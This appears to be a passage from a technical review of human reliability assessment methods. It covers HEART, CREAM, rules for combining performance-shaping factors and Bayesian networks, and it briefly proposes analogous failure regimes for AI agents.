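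Sources also disagree about whether HEART is additive or multiplicative. Bell and Williams call it an "additive factors method", while Baweja and colleagues class it as multiplicative. The formula multiplies the effects. Adding the two increases in the example (4 and 4) to the starting value of 1 would give a combined effect of 9 and an error probability of 0.027, about a third of HEART's answer.

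Multiplication is the same as addition on a logarithmic scale, which might explain the name. But the formula still conflicts with the interviewee's defence of treating the conditions as independent, which was that there is no evidence of factors combining to produce more than the sum of their parts. HEART multiplies the factors, and the product exceeds that sum. Williams seems to have chosen the formula largely for practical reasons. According to the interviewee, multiplication was simple and intuitive, and people had difficulty with percentages when the developers tried them.

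### Thirty years of new evidence

Williams built HEART before researchers could easily search databases, so some users worried that its data were out of date. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources to check the error-producing conditions. They accepted a study only if it had at least 10 people per condition, participants representative of the working population and usable data on errors. They excluded results based on reaction times because turning a delay into an error rate requires further assumptions. Only 180 papers qualified.

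For each condition, they looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using expert judgement to deal with outliers. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two.

| Condition | Original multiplier | Revised multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep |
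| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Unnecessary extra team members | 1.03 per person | 1.2 |
| Age, for recall, recognition and detection tasks | 1.02 | 1.16 for every ten years from 25 to 85 |
| Distraction or interruption | none | up to 4 |
| Time of day | none | 2.4 |

The time-of-day multiplier compares the least reliable hour, around 3 in the morning, with the most reliable, around 4 in the afternoon. The size of the distraction effect surprised Bell and Williams, who had thought a major disruption might raise errors by several orders of magnitude.

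Bell and Williams conclude that the literature supports HEART well and that the method needs only minor adjustments. That conclusion is rather generous, because they kept conditions that no new evidence challenged, as well as those that new evidence supported. For example, they kept the ×2.5 multiplier for conflicting short-term and long-term objectives even though nobody had researched that condition systematically. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company co-funded the work with Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

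Some of the revisions also have little evidence behind them. The new multiplier for extra team members relies on the two studies behind the original value and one later study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was in the car. The stress studies found effects ranging from almost none (1.02) to 2.2, and the highest figure comes from comparing more anxious people with less anxious ones. Bell and Williams describe the ×2 multiplier they chose for stress as prudent until better evidence appears. For inconsistent displays, they chose a multiplier of 3 and cite a master's thesis that found a factor of 2.2.

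They argue that any doubts concern the size of each condition's effect, not its existence or ranking. But the formula multiplies these sizes, so doubts about them carry over to its results. The rankings aren't entirely stable either, since inconsistent displays moved from near the bottom of the list to level with inexperience and inadequate checking.

All six revisions were upward and applied to conditions among the last ten on the list. None of the ten strongest conditions changed. The original estimates may have been good, but this could also reflect a limit on what ordinary experiments can find, because only a task with an error rate below 6% under good conditions could show the full effect of unfamiliarity.

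Bell and Williams also checked the task types. They searched about 35,000 papers and found 175 usable data sources, which mostly agreed with the original values but left important gaps at the lowest and highest error probabilities. The gap at the low end matters more for risk assessment, because well-designed safety tasks belong there and types G and H already have very wide ranges. In *Evaluation and Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2017) combine the reviews of task types and error-producing conditions, and again recommend only minor adjustments.

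### How accurate the estimates are

In 1988, Williams reported two validation exercises on the operation of nuclear plants, one by himself and one by British Nuclear Fuels. Chandler and colleagues quote his results, in which the estimates tended to be slightly too high, which is the safer direction. Of the estimates, 70% fell within a factor of 10 of the measured value and more than 85% within a factor of 100. With two hours of training, assessors could expect to get about 80% within a factor of 10 and more than 95% within a factor of 100.

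Williams called this precision "reasonable". In the pump example, the estimate of 0.075 would be within a factor of 10 of any true value from 0.0075 to 0.75. That may be enough to tell a negligible error from a dominant one, but not to choose between two designs whose estimates differ by a factor of 3. The figures also apply to complete estimates, in which errors in the nominal value and the multipliers can cancel, so they provide little evidence for any particular multiplier.

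HEART has been independently tested at least once. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) reports that Kirwan and colleagues validated HEART in 1997 alongside THERP and JHEDI, a fast screening method for the nuclear industry. All three were reasonably accurate, and none outperformed the others. Matching THERP is a good result for HEART, since THERP assessors can need one to two weeks of training.

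## CREAM and its control modes

CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, begins with the working context instead of the task. Erik Hollnagel published it in 1998 as an alternative to first-generation methods, which critics thought poorly explained how operators come to fail. The analyst rates nine common performance conditions (CPCs), CREAM's name for performance-shaping factors. The ratings determine a control mode, the degree to which operators govern their next action. Each of the four modes has its own range of error probabilities.

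CREAM has two versions. The basic version is a quick screen that uses no nominal probability or multipliers. The extended version, for tasks that need closer analysis, returns to multiplying a nominal probability.

### Nine conditions and four modes

Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, list the possible ratings and their expected effects on reliability:

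| Condition | Improving | Neutral | Reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of organisation | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient, deficient |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Interface and operational support | Supportive | Adequate, tolerable | Inappropriate |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate |
| Number of simultaneous goals | none | Fewer than capacity, matching capacity | More than capacity |
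| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate |
| Time of day | none | Day | Night |
| Training and expertise | Adequate, high experience | Adequate, limited experience | Inadequate |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Efficient, inefficient | Deficient |

In CREAM, an inefficient organisation reduces reliability, but surprisingly, an inefficient crew or a temporary shortage of time doesn't. The interviewee on CREAM told Baweja and colleagues that available time means the time people think they have.

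SPAR-H multiplies its factors as if they were independent. Hollnagel thought that the conditions in CREAM could not be independent, so he added a rule that adjusts four of them. Working conditions, for example, depend on organisation, interface, available time, time of day and training. If the analyst rates working conditions as neutral but at least four of those five point the same way, the rating changes to match them. Crew collaboration depends only on organisation and training, and its rating changes only if both point the same way. Shirali, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN*, give the example of a crew rated as efficient, which counts as neutral, in a deficient organisation with inadequate training. The rule changes the crew's rating from neutral to reducing.

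The analyst then counts the improving and reducing conditions and looks up the two counts on a chart, which gives the control mode.

| Control mode | How operators choose the next action | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | They have time to consider wider goals and look ahead | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | They follow a known plan or procedure, with some improvising | 0.001 to 0.1 |
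| Opportunistic | They go by habit or by whatever stands out, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Their choice is haphazard or unpredictable | 0.1 to 1 |

The type of task does not directly affect the interval. Closing a valve and diagnosing a fault get the same interval if their nine ratings are the same, whereas SPAR-H starts them from different nominal values. The intervals also overlap, so an error probability of 0.05 is consistent with both tactical and opportunistic control.

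### A hydrogen leak in the basic version

*A French Experiment About CREAM* (Fauchille and Roisin, 2016) describes a trial of the method at IRSN, the French institute for nuclear safety. The paper includes an invented case in which hydrogen leaks from a pipe in a room whose exhaust fan has failed. Alarms sound at 3 and 7 minutes, and at 20 minutes the air can explode. The operators have to respond to the alarm, select the right procedure and close a valve.

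Fauchille and Roisin rate working conditions as incompatible because new alarms keep interrupting the operators. They also rate the number of goals as more than the operators' capacity. They judge the procedures good enough to improve reliability and the other six conditions neutral. With two conditions reducing reliability and one improving it, the chart gives tactical control and an error probability between 0.001 and 0.1.

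None of the adjustment rules applies here. If the organisation were deficient and the training inadequate, though, there would be four reducing conditions. Crew collaboration, which was neutral, depends on those two and would change to match them, becoming the fifth. Five reducing conditions against one improving condition gives opportunistic control, with a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.5. Four against one would give the same mode, so the rule doesn't change the result in this case. It matters only when a count is near the edge of a region on the chart.

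### The same leak in the extended version

In the extended version, the analyst breaks the task into steps and assigns each one to a cognitive function: observation, interpretation, planning or execution. The analyst then picks each step's most likely failure from a list of 13 types, whose nominal probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.2. Each condition has a weight that depends on both its rating and the cognitive function. A poor organisation, for instance, raises the probability of planning and execution failures but has no effect on observation or interpretation.

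Closing the valve is an execution step. Fauchille and Roisin choose the failure type "missed action", which has a nominal probability of 0.03, because an action that comes too late to prevent an explosion is as bad as no action. Hollnagel's weights for execution are 2 for incompatible working conditions, 2 for too many goals, 0.8 for appropriate procedures and 1 for the neutral conditions.

0.03 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.096

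Fauchille and Roisin report this as 0.09, which is just inside the tactical interval, so the two versions agree. Some of the analysts at IRSN were unsure whether to rate the alarm procedures "appropriate" or "acceptable". Rating them "acceptable" changes the weight from 0.8 to 1 and the result to 0.12, which is outside the interval.

The choice of failure type matters more. CREAM also lists "action performed at wrong time", with a nominal probability of 0.003. An analyst who classified a late valve closure this way would get 0.0096, a tenth of the first answer, for the same crew and conditions.

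The analyst also has to combine the steps' failure probabilities into one for the whole task. Fauchille and Roisin use the probability for the least reliable step, which seems too low when every step has to succeed. If responding to the alarm and closing the valve each fail independently with a probability of 0.096, at least one fails 18% of the time.

In the harder variant, deficient organisation and inadequate training each have a weight of 2 for execution, which raises the failure probability to 0.38. If the analyst also carries over the adjusted rating for crew collaboration, which has a weight of 5, the product is 1.92 and has to be capped at 1, meaning certain failure. The same adjustment had no effect in the basic version.

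IRSN then used CREAM for about thirty possible failures in its first risk assessment of explosions inside a plant. Excluding tasks that left the operators no time, the estimated failure probabilities ranged from 0.0012 to 0.48, although the analysts varied only four of the nine conditions. Fauchille and Roisin were satisfied with how the method ranked the failures, but they found its definitions too vague to give reproducible ratings and wrote a user guide with default ratings. They also had to rate the control room and the field operator's location separately, because one can be calm while the other is full of smoke.

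### How often the two versions agree

Bedford and Bayley compared the two versions for every possible set of ratings. The nine conditions have two, three or four levels each, which makes 31,104 combinations. Of these, 52% give tactical control, 37% opportunistic, 7% scrambled and 4% strategic. These shares don't predict how often real operators are in each mode, because the count weights all combinations equally, including unusual ones such as a badly run plant with an untrained night crew.

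For each combination, Bedford and Bayley also calculated the extended version's 13 failure probabilities and checked whether they fell inside the basic version's interval. All 13 did so in less than 1% of combinations, though a single value outside the interval was enough to fail this test. On average, almost 70% of the probabilities fell inside. An analyst who screens a task with the basic version and then studies it with the extended one therefore has roughly a 3 in 10 chance of getting a probability outside the original interval.

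Different ratings or a redrawn chart wouldn't fix this. The nominal probabilities of the three observation failures differ by a factor of up to 70, and the conditions multiply all three by the same weight, so the ratios between them stay the same unless the cap at 1 reduces them. The opportunistic interval spans only a factor of 50 and the scrambled interval only a factor of 10, so neither is wide enough for all three.

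Nearly 10% of the extended version's values reach the cut-off of 1. For execution failures, the combined weight ranges from 0.0512 to 4,800, and even the smallest nominal probability, 0.0005, exceeds 1 when multiplied by 4,800. CREAM has the same weakness as plain multiplication in SPAR-H and HEART, and truncation hides the differences between the worst situations.

Bedford and Bayley's paper is an unfinished draft, but anyone can check its central result from the published tables. They conclude that the basic version of CREAM isn't a simplification of the extended one and that analysts should treat the two as separate models. They add that Hollnagel offered his numbers as plausible, not definitive.

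They also found a better screening method, which uses the cognitive function and the number of improving conditions minus the number of reducing ones. For execution failures, each additional point on this score roughly halves the failure probability. The resulting intervals are, on average, less than half as wide as those from the basic version. *Flight safety assessment based on a modified human error risk quantification approach* uses a simplified form of CREAM that works in much the same way, multiplying the nominal value by about 1.8 for each point on a combined score of the conditions.

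In both of these, the error probability changes smoothly as conditions improve or get worse, with no jump when the count crosses from one control mode to another. The extended version can't be evidence of whether real error rates jump, because Hollnagel built it from multipliers. But an analyst who wants only an error probability loses little by leaving the modes out.

### Hollnagel's later view

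Hollnagel soon began to move away from error probabilities. *Failures without errors* (Fujita and Hollnagel, 2004) revised the basic version so that the ratings gave a mean failure rate directly, without reference to human error. In 2012, Hollnagel added a disclaimer to *CREAM*, the introduction on his website, saying that the method was obsolete from his point of view.

He gives three reasons. CREAM focuses on how actions fail rather than on how performance varies. It treats the human as one component and leaves out the rest of the system. It also indirectly supports the concept of error, which he considers empty. He also calls "cognitive reliability" a misleading oversimplification. His later method, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), describes how people carry out a function and how that varies. He writes that CREAM could have been something like FRAM "if I had known then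 what I know now".

These objections concern the method's purpose and do not depend on whether its estimates were accurate. A risk analyst who still needs a number for an event tree may not find them decisive. The second objection also applies to AI, since an assessment that rates a model and ignores its scaffold would make the same mistake.

Other researchers have kept using CREAM, sometimes with the wrong arithmetic. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Study on Human Error in Emergency Activities*, applied it to chemical spills from road tankers but averaged the nine weights when they should have multiplied them. Averaging makes context nearly irrelevant, which is the opposite of what Hollnagel intended. For the hydrogen leak, it would give a weight of 1.2 instead of 3.2, and an error probability of 0.036. Even a condition with a weight of 5 would raise the average only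 to 1.44 if the other eight were neutral.

### What a control mode adds to a multiplier

A control mode predicts what kind of errors people make as well as how often they err, while a multiplier changes only the frequency. Operators in tactical control may carry out the wrong procedure correctly. In opportunistic control, they may respond to the loudest alarm and forget a quieter but more serious one. In scrambled control, their actions may have little to do with the problem. Each mode calls for a different remedy. A better procedure helps a crew in tactical control but does little for one in scrambled control, because that crew isn't following a procedure.

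The control modes come from Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model, which he and David Woods developed further in 2005. Hollnagel and Woods describe each mode by the number of goals people pursue, how much time they feel they have, how carefully they evaluate results and how they select actions. In this model, people can lose control during a disturbance and regain it later. An early mistake may use up time and push the crew into a worse mode, where it makes more mistakes. The basic version of CREAM leaves out these changes because it assigns one mode to the whole situation.

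Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, tried to identify the control modes by watching people. Twenty-two trainee fire officers in Sweden, in two groups, acted as a command staff during simulations of a plane crash and a truck accident with hazardous goods. The researchers recorded the exercises, divided them into time intervals and assigned each interval a mode. They could see whether a team looked for information, compared options, followed a procedure or got distracted by an alarm, but they added a questionnaire because they couldn't see how many goals the team had in mind or how much time it thought it had.

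Lindbom and colleagues report that the protocol detected differences between teams and that loss of control corresponded to the opportunistic or scrambled mode. The first result is useful because it suggests that observers can assign modes from behaviour. The second is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, since scrambled control is defined partly by haphazard action. Two groups are also too few to show that each mode has its own error rate.

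A "higher" mode is not always better. Hollnagel and Woods did not rank the modes in general, although CREAM's intervals imply a ranking. A crew with ten seconds to act may do better by reaching for the obvious switch than by comparing plans.

### Possible regimes for an AI agent

Nobody seems to have applied control modes to AI agents, so the three regimes below are only a proposal. They describe what an engineer could look for in the log of an agent's run.

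| Regime | Signs in the log | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Following a plan | Actions match a stated plan, and the agent checks results against the goal | A wrong plan, competently carried out |
| Reacting to the last output | Each action answers the latest message or error, with no link to the plan | A forgotten requirement, or a fix for a symptom |
| Looping | The agent repeats the same action without new information | No result before the budget runs out |

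If agents do have regimes like these, a condition could affect the failure rate mainly by changing how often each one occurs. In an invented example, an agent fails 5% of runs when it follows a plan, 30% when it reacts and 95% when it loops. With reliable tools, it follows a plan in 90% of runs, reacts in 8% and loops in 2%, for an overall failure rate of 8.8%. Unreliable tools change the shares to 60%, 25% and 15%, and the failure rate rises to about 25%, a multiplier of 2.8.

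A second agent could do equally well with reliable tools but have a scaffold that interrupts it when it repeats itself. With unreliable tools, its regime shares become 75%, 23% and 2%, and it fails 12.6% of the time, so its multiplier is 1.4. An analyst who applied the 2.8 measured on the first agent to the second would predict twice the true failure rate, because equally unreliable tools change the two agents' regime shares by different amounts.

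An agent's log records every action and any plan the agent wrote down, so some things are easier to observe than they were with the fire officers. But a written plan may not determine the next action, so the engineer has to check whether the two match. An agent may also move between regimes during a run, as a crew does, and a single label for the run would not show this.

Looping poses another difficulty because it is already close to being a failure. If engineers label runs after they end, the looping regime will have a high failure rate almost by definition. They would have to assign the regime from an early part of the run, say the first ten actions, and then test whether the regime predicts the outcome better than the conditions alone. If it doesn't, the regimes only describe failed runs, and an ordinary multiplier would work as well.

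## Combining factors that overlap or interact

SPAR-H, HEART and the extended version of CREAM all multiply the effects of their factors, as if each effect were the same whatever the other conditions. CREAM does adjust a few related ratings first. Analysts often use "dependence" for four different problems that multiplying can cause, only some of which involve counting an effect twice.

### Four kinds of dependence

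The definitions of two factors can overlap. SPAR-H lists several alarms sounding at once as an example of high stress, and its complexity multipliers come from THERP's estimates for responding to simultaneous alarms. If six alarms go off, an analyst could cite them as evidence of both high stress (×2) and high complexity (×5), counting the same fact twice and getting a multiplier of ×10. The remedy is to rewrite the definitions so that they overlap less, as Laumann and Rasmussen recommend for SPAR-H. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, adds that factors with separate definitions can still influence each other, but that this influence can't be studied properly while the definitions overlap.

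Two factors can also tend to occur together even though they describe different things. A plant whose managers neglect the control room may have both badly labelled switches and out-of-date procedures. These are separate faults, and a crew facing both is worse off than a crew facing one. Applying a multiplier for each counts each fault once, provided each multiplier measures the effect of one fault without the other. But if someone estimated the multiplier for labels by comparing neglected plants with good ones, it also includes the effect of the procedures, and applying both multipliers counts that effect twice.

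Sometimes one factor causes another, as when a crew with too little time becomes stressed and the stress leads to more errors. If the multiplier for time covers the whole effect of a short deadline, including the stress, adding a multiplier for stress counts the stress twice. If it covers only the direct effect, such as skipped checks, both multipliers are needed. SPAR-H's ×10 for barely adequate time, which compares crews with 20 and 30 minutes, presumably includes whatever stress the shorter deadline causes.

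Two factors interact when their joint effect differs from the product of their separate effects. An experienced crew may cope with a poor procedure, and a new crew may cope with a good one, but a new crew with a poor procedure may fail. Multiplying the two factors' multipliers then gives the wrong failure rate, even if each multiplier is correct and nothing is double counted.

Factors can interact without being correlated. Park, Jung and Kim (2019), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, mention a study in which some error probabilities rose dramatically when procedures and experience were both poor, though these two factors may be uncorrelated.

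### Correlations in Korean event reports

Park and colleagues reviewed reports of 222 unplanned reactor trips and safety-system activations at Korean nuclear plants between 2002 and 2017. Operator errors contributed to 64 of them. For each of these 64 events, they coded each SPAR-H factor as 1 if it had contributed to the error, according to the report, and 0 if not. Procedures contributed in 73% of the events and experience or training in 63%, but stress in only 17% and available time in 16%.

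They then calculated the correlation between each pair of factors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always appear together. The published values match the factor counts only if the calculation includes the 158 events without operator errors, in which every factor scores 0. Leaving those events out changes some of the results considerably:

| Pair of factors | Published correlation | Recalculated for the 64 events with errors |
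|---|---|---|
| Stress and available time | 0.651 | 0.60 |
| Procedures and experience/training | 0.646 | 0.12 |
| Stress and fitness for duty | 0.593 | 0.57 |
| Stress and complexity | 0.588 | 0.52 |
| Complexity and work processes | 0.526 | 0.40 |
| Complexity and available time | 0.524 | 0.45 |

Procedures contributed to 47 of the errors and training to 40, so they would coincide in about 29 events by chance. The published correlation implies that they coincided in 31. Stress and available time would coincide in fewer than 2 events by chance, but they coincided in 7.

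Neither column gives the correlation among crews in general. The published values are probably too high, because a badly trained crew that made no error scores 0 for training. The recalculated values may be too low. If poor procedures and poor training can each cause an error alone, errors made with good procedures will more often involve poor training, which lowers the correlation among errors.

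Park and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which six crews of three operators each worked through six accident scenarios in a control-room simulator. They treated the operators' workload ratings as equivalent to stress in SPAR-H. Workload had correlations of only 0.05 with available time and 0.13 with complexity. These results differ greatly from those in the event reports, but only one of the 36 runs had insufficient time, so the experiment barely tested the effect of a shortage. Investigators who read that a crew was short of time may also be more likely to conclude that it was stressed. Either way, the correlation seems to depend on where the data come from, so a correction that uses one figure for all plants would be hard to justify.

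Park and colleagues used the same experiment to test SPAR-H's multiplication. For each run, they multiplied the values for experience, complexity and available time and compared the product with the observed error rate. The correlation was 0.085, which is not statistically significant. A formula using two groups of related factors reached 0.530, but they had fitted it to the same 36 runs, and it included workload and two other measures that the SPAR-H score lacked. One run also had a SPAR-H score of 150 while no other exceeded 15, so an ordinary correlation would depend heavily on that run.

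One way to handle correlated factors is to use fewer of them. Methods use anywhere from one factor to 50 or more, and Boring (2010), in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, doubts that longer lists have clearly improved the analysis. Park and colleagues report that Boring's correlations from 82 American incident reports suggested two groups: one of available time, stress, complexity, experience and fitness for duty, and another of procedures, interface and work processes.

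### Correcting a multiplier for correlation

Takao and colleagues used the 0.588 from the Korean reports to correct SPAR-H's multipliers for stress and complexity. They reasoned that crews facing complex tasks also tend to be stressed, so a multiplier of 5 for complexity already contains some of the effect of stress. They split the 5 into x, the effect of complexity alone, and y, the effect of the stress that usually comes with it:

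x × y = 5

To find y, they treated the multipliers as normally distributed and equally variable. With an average of 1 for both, the correlation then gives the stress to expect at a given level of complexity:

y = 1 + 0.588 × (x − 1)

Solving the two equations gives x = 2.59 and y = 1.93. The multipliers for high complexity and extreme stress therefore each fall from 5 to 2.59, and the combined multiplier for a task with both drops from 25 to 6.7. The correction also weakens favourable factors, since the multiplier for an obvious diagnosis rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

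The most important assumption is that the published multiplier of 5 already includes the other factor's effect. It is unclear whether THERP's estimates for simultaneous alarms include the stress that alarms cause. If they don't, the correction removes an effect that SPAR-H was right to count. The normal distribution is also a poor fit, because it allows negative multipliers and because SPAR-H has only a few unevenly spaced levels. Takao and colleagues also apply the 0.588 to the sizes of the multipliers, although it describes how often two factors contributed to the same event.

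The exact correlation has little effect on the corrected multiplier, as long as the correlation is substantial. The recalculated 0.52 would give 2.67 instead of 2.59, but the simulator's 0.13 would give about 3.7. The calculation is a useful warning that correlation could halve a multiplier, but it doesn't establish that 2.59 is a better value for the table.

### Whether effects multiply or add

Baweja and colleagues asked eight developers and researchers of human reliability methods why most methods multiply performance-shaping factors. The main reason they gave was convention, since THERP multiplied and later methods followed it. They offered no strong mathematical justification, and most didn't regard the question as central.

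Multiplication, which some preferred as the more cautious method, gives higher estimates only when the factors are adverse. Two favourable factors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which gives the lowest, and so least cautious, estimate of the available methods.

All but one of the interviewees thought that factors affect one another, but they gave practical reasons why their methods mostly don't account for this. The developer interviewed about NARA, the nuclear adaptation of HEART, had looked for relationships in limited data and in sessions with experts but found no robust pattern.

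The experimental literature leans towards additive effects. Baweja and colleagues cite reviews by Xing and colleagues (2015) and by Liu and Liu (2020), and say that the papers addressing the question directly seem to favour an additive form. They also describe two studies by Mount and colleagues in which ability and conscientiousness affected job performance without interacting. Studies of combined stresses such as heat and noise had mixed results, but mostly found additive effects and very rarely larger ones. Some combinations may do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The interviewee on HEART, for example, mentioned noise offsetting the effects of lost sleep. However, the interviewee on NARA recalled data in which several factors together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

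This evidence may not transfer to error probabilities. Mount and colleagues measured job performance, and two factors that lower a performance score additively could still multiply the chance of a particular mistake. The choice of scale also determines what counts as an interaction. Suppose the nominal error probability is 0.01 and each of two factors alone raises it to 0.05. Adding the two increases gives 0.09 for both factors together, while multiplying the two fivefold effects gives 0.25. If the true figure is 0.15, a researcher who expected addition could report that the factors make each other worse, and one who expected multiplication could report that they partly cancel.

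Whether factors tend to occur together doesn't determine how their effects combine. Effects can multiply even when the factors occur together only by chance, and they can add even when the factors always occur together. Baweja and colleagues blur this distinction when they say that an additive form suits independent factors and that a multiplicative one may suit factors that aren't independent. Multiplying also assumes a kind of independence, namely that a factor's proportional effect stays the same at every level of the others. The developers' belief that factors interact therefore doesn't justify multiplying.

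It isn't always obvious whether a method adds factors or multiplies them. Baweja and colleagues class SLIM, the Success Likelihood Index Methodology of the 1980s, as the additive exception. Experts rate and weight the factors, and the analyst adds up the weighted ratings. But the analyst then uses this total to calculate the logarithm of the error probability, so each factor still multiplies the probability itself.

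One interviewee suggested testing three factors at a time. With two levels per factor, each experiment would need eight combinations, and covering every group of three among SPAR-H's eight factors would take 56 experiments. Control-room crews are too scarce for this, but researchers can run an AI component far more often.

### One case under several rules

Suppose three factors have multipliers of 5, 5 and 2. Multiplying them gives ×50. The additive rule starts at 1 and adds each multiplier's excess over 1, which gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1, or ×10.

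The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA mixes the two approaches. For each type of failure, such as failing to detect or to understand a problem, it calculates

P = [1 − (1 − B1)(1 − B2)(1 − B3)] × [1 + (W1 − 1) + (W2 − 1) + ...] / R

Each B is an error probability for one of three base factors: the availability and reliability of information, task complexity, and scenario familiarity. These probabilities replace the nominal value when conditions are less than ideal. The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the base factors leads to failure, assuming they act independently. Each W is the weight of one of up to 17 other factors, called modifiers, and the method adds up the amounts by which these weights exceed 1. R is a recovery factor, which lowers the result when the crew has a chance to correct the error.

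To apply this to the example, let one of the ×5 factors be complexity, with a base probability of 0.05, and let the other two be modifiers. With R = 1 and a nominal probability of 0.01, the rules give:

| Rule | Calculation | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probability | 0.01 × 5 × 5 × 2 | 0.50 |
| Multiply the odds, as in SPAR-H's correction | odds of 1/99 × 50 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, as in IDHEAS-ECA | 0.05 × (1 + 4 + 1) | 0.30 |
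| Add the excesses | 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 4 + 1) | 0.10 |

The mixed result depends on how the method classifies each factor. If both ×5 factors were classified as base factors, the result would be 0.195 instead of 0.30. Baweja and colleagues found no other method that distinguishes base factors from modifiers, and no conclusive evidence on whether the distinction is justified.

A simulator study with 20 crews could separate the extremes in this example, since on average 10 crews would fail if the effects multiply and only 2 if they add. Checking that each ×5 factor has that effect alone would be harder, because on average only one of 20 crews would fail with just that factor present.

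Adding also has problems. It can produce negative probabilities, since two favourable factors of 0.1 would give 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. It can also produce probabilities above 1. Baweja and colleagues tested IDHEAS-ECA on 3,671 scenarios for each type of failure, combining that type's three most severe modifiers with a range of base probabilities. The result exceeded 1 in 2% of scenarios for team coordination, 20% for detection, 28% for execution, 80% for decision-making and 86% for understanding. The highest result was 48.

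These cases were deliberately extreme, so the percentages don't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. The review's main text gives a different range, from about 1% to nearly 50%, apparently because of a mix-up between the percentages and the sizes of the results. Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped transformation that keeps the scenarios in the same order and leaves the base probability unchanged when there are no modifiers. Multiplying the odds also has both properties.

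### Bayesian networks

With a Bayesian network, analysts don't need a single rule for combining all the factors. The network is a diagram with a node for each factor and one for the error, and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values.

In an invented example, time is short on 20% of occasions. Stress is high on 60% of those occasions and on 10% of the others. The error probabilities are:

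| Time | Stress | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Enough | Normal | 0.01 |
| Enough | High | 0.02 |
| Short | Normal | 0.05 |
| Short | High | 0.15 |

Short time alone multiplies the error probability by 5 and high stress alone by 2, but together they multiply it by 15 rather than 10, so the two interact. An analyst who had only the plant's overall error rates would calculate larger factors for each. Crews short of time fail 11% of the time and other crews 1.1%, a factor of 10. Stressed crews fail 9.8% of the time and unstressed crews 1.4%, a factor of 7. Multiplying the baseline error probability of 0.01 by both factors gives 0.70 for a hurried, stressed crew, but the true figure is 0.15. Ignoring the interaction lowers the estimate, but double counting the overlap between short time and stress raises it by more.

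The network gives 0.15 if the analyst knows that time is short and stress is high, and 0.11 if the analyst knows only that time is short. It handles correlation, causation and interaction together, but it can't fix overlapping definitions.

Groth, working under Ali Mosleh at the University of Maryland, developed a procedure for building such networks using data from nuclear plant events. The analyst first merges factors that are too rare to study separately, then draws an arrow between two factors if their correlation is above 0.3, unless a shared cause or effect explains the correlation. Experts decide which way the arrow points, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

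Other researchers have looked for more systematic ways to identify causes. *Performance Shaping Factor Dependency Assessment* (2024) applies mediation analysis to aviation accident reports to test whether one factor acts through another. *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines correlations with DEMATEL, a technique that maps how factors influence each other, usually from expert ratings.

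Groth also used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups variables that vary together, to find "error contexts". These are combinations of factors that supposedly raise the error probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. One such context consists of training, teamwork, workload and complexity. But the grouping is weak evidence of an interaction. It shows that the factors tend to appear together in failures, which could happen even if their effects only added up.

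The data requirements are the main obstacle. If all eight SPAR-H factors point directly to the error, the error's table needs 256 entries even with two levels per factor, and 32,400 with SPAR-H's actual levels for diagnosis. Groth explains that software can learn a network only from a large sample without missing values. With less data, analysts have to estimate the tables from correlations or ask experts to fill them in, so some entries may be no better supported than SPAR-H's multipliers.

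The sample also has to include successes. Groth's analysis used only known failures, which show how common a factor is among errors. By Bayes' theorem, the error probability with a factor present, divided by the average error probability, equals the share of errors with the factor divided by the share of all attempts with it. If time is short in 16% of errors, roughly as in the Korean reports, and in 2% of all attempts, crews short of time fail 8 times as often as the average crew. If time is short in 16% of both errors and attempts, they fail at the average rate. Event reports alone don't show how often time is short across all attempts.

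## Whether an error probability exists without a context

The formulas for combining factors start from a base error probability for the task. Some critics argue that this isn't the probability of any real event, because people always act in some situation. They also argue that applying multipliers afterwards can't restore the context the analyst left out.

### What a base rate leaves out

In 1990, Dougherty called for a second generation of human reliability methods, but the call went almost unheard. He repeated it in *Context and human reliability analysis* (1993). He objected to tables of error probabilities meant to apply nearly anywhere, because an analyst can take a number from them without learning what the operators would be trying to do.

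His examples include operators who had a reason for their mistake. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but a gauge showed the level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the coolant's pressure. The operators had received seven significant signals within 28 seconds of the valve opening. They concluded that there was too much water and stopped the pumps that were adding more.

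Multiplying a base rate by factors for stress, complexity and a misleading display doesn't suit this error, because those factors adjust how often a usual mistake happens, and stopping the pumps was a sensible response to what the operators believed. Other crews with the same training and gauge might well have done the same. If so, the probability of the error is close to 1 with the misleading gauge and close to 0 without it. The ratio is specific to that gauge in that accident, so an analyst can't apply it to misleading displays in general.

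Hollnagel had a related objection to methods such as THERP, which break a task into steps and assign a probability to each. According to Dougherty, the objection was that these methods assume the steps on paper match the units in which people succeed or fail. Dougherty adds that analysts have no rule for when to stop dividing a task. For Hollnagel, the context governs which action people choose next, the idea behind CREAM's control modes.

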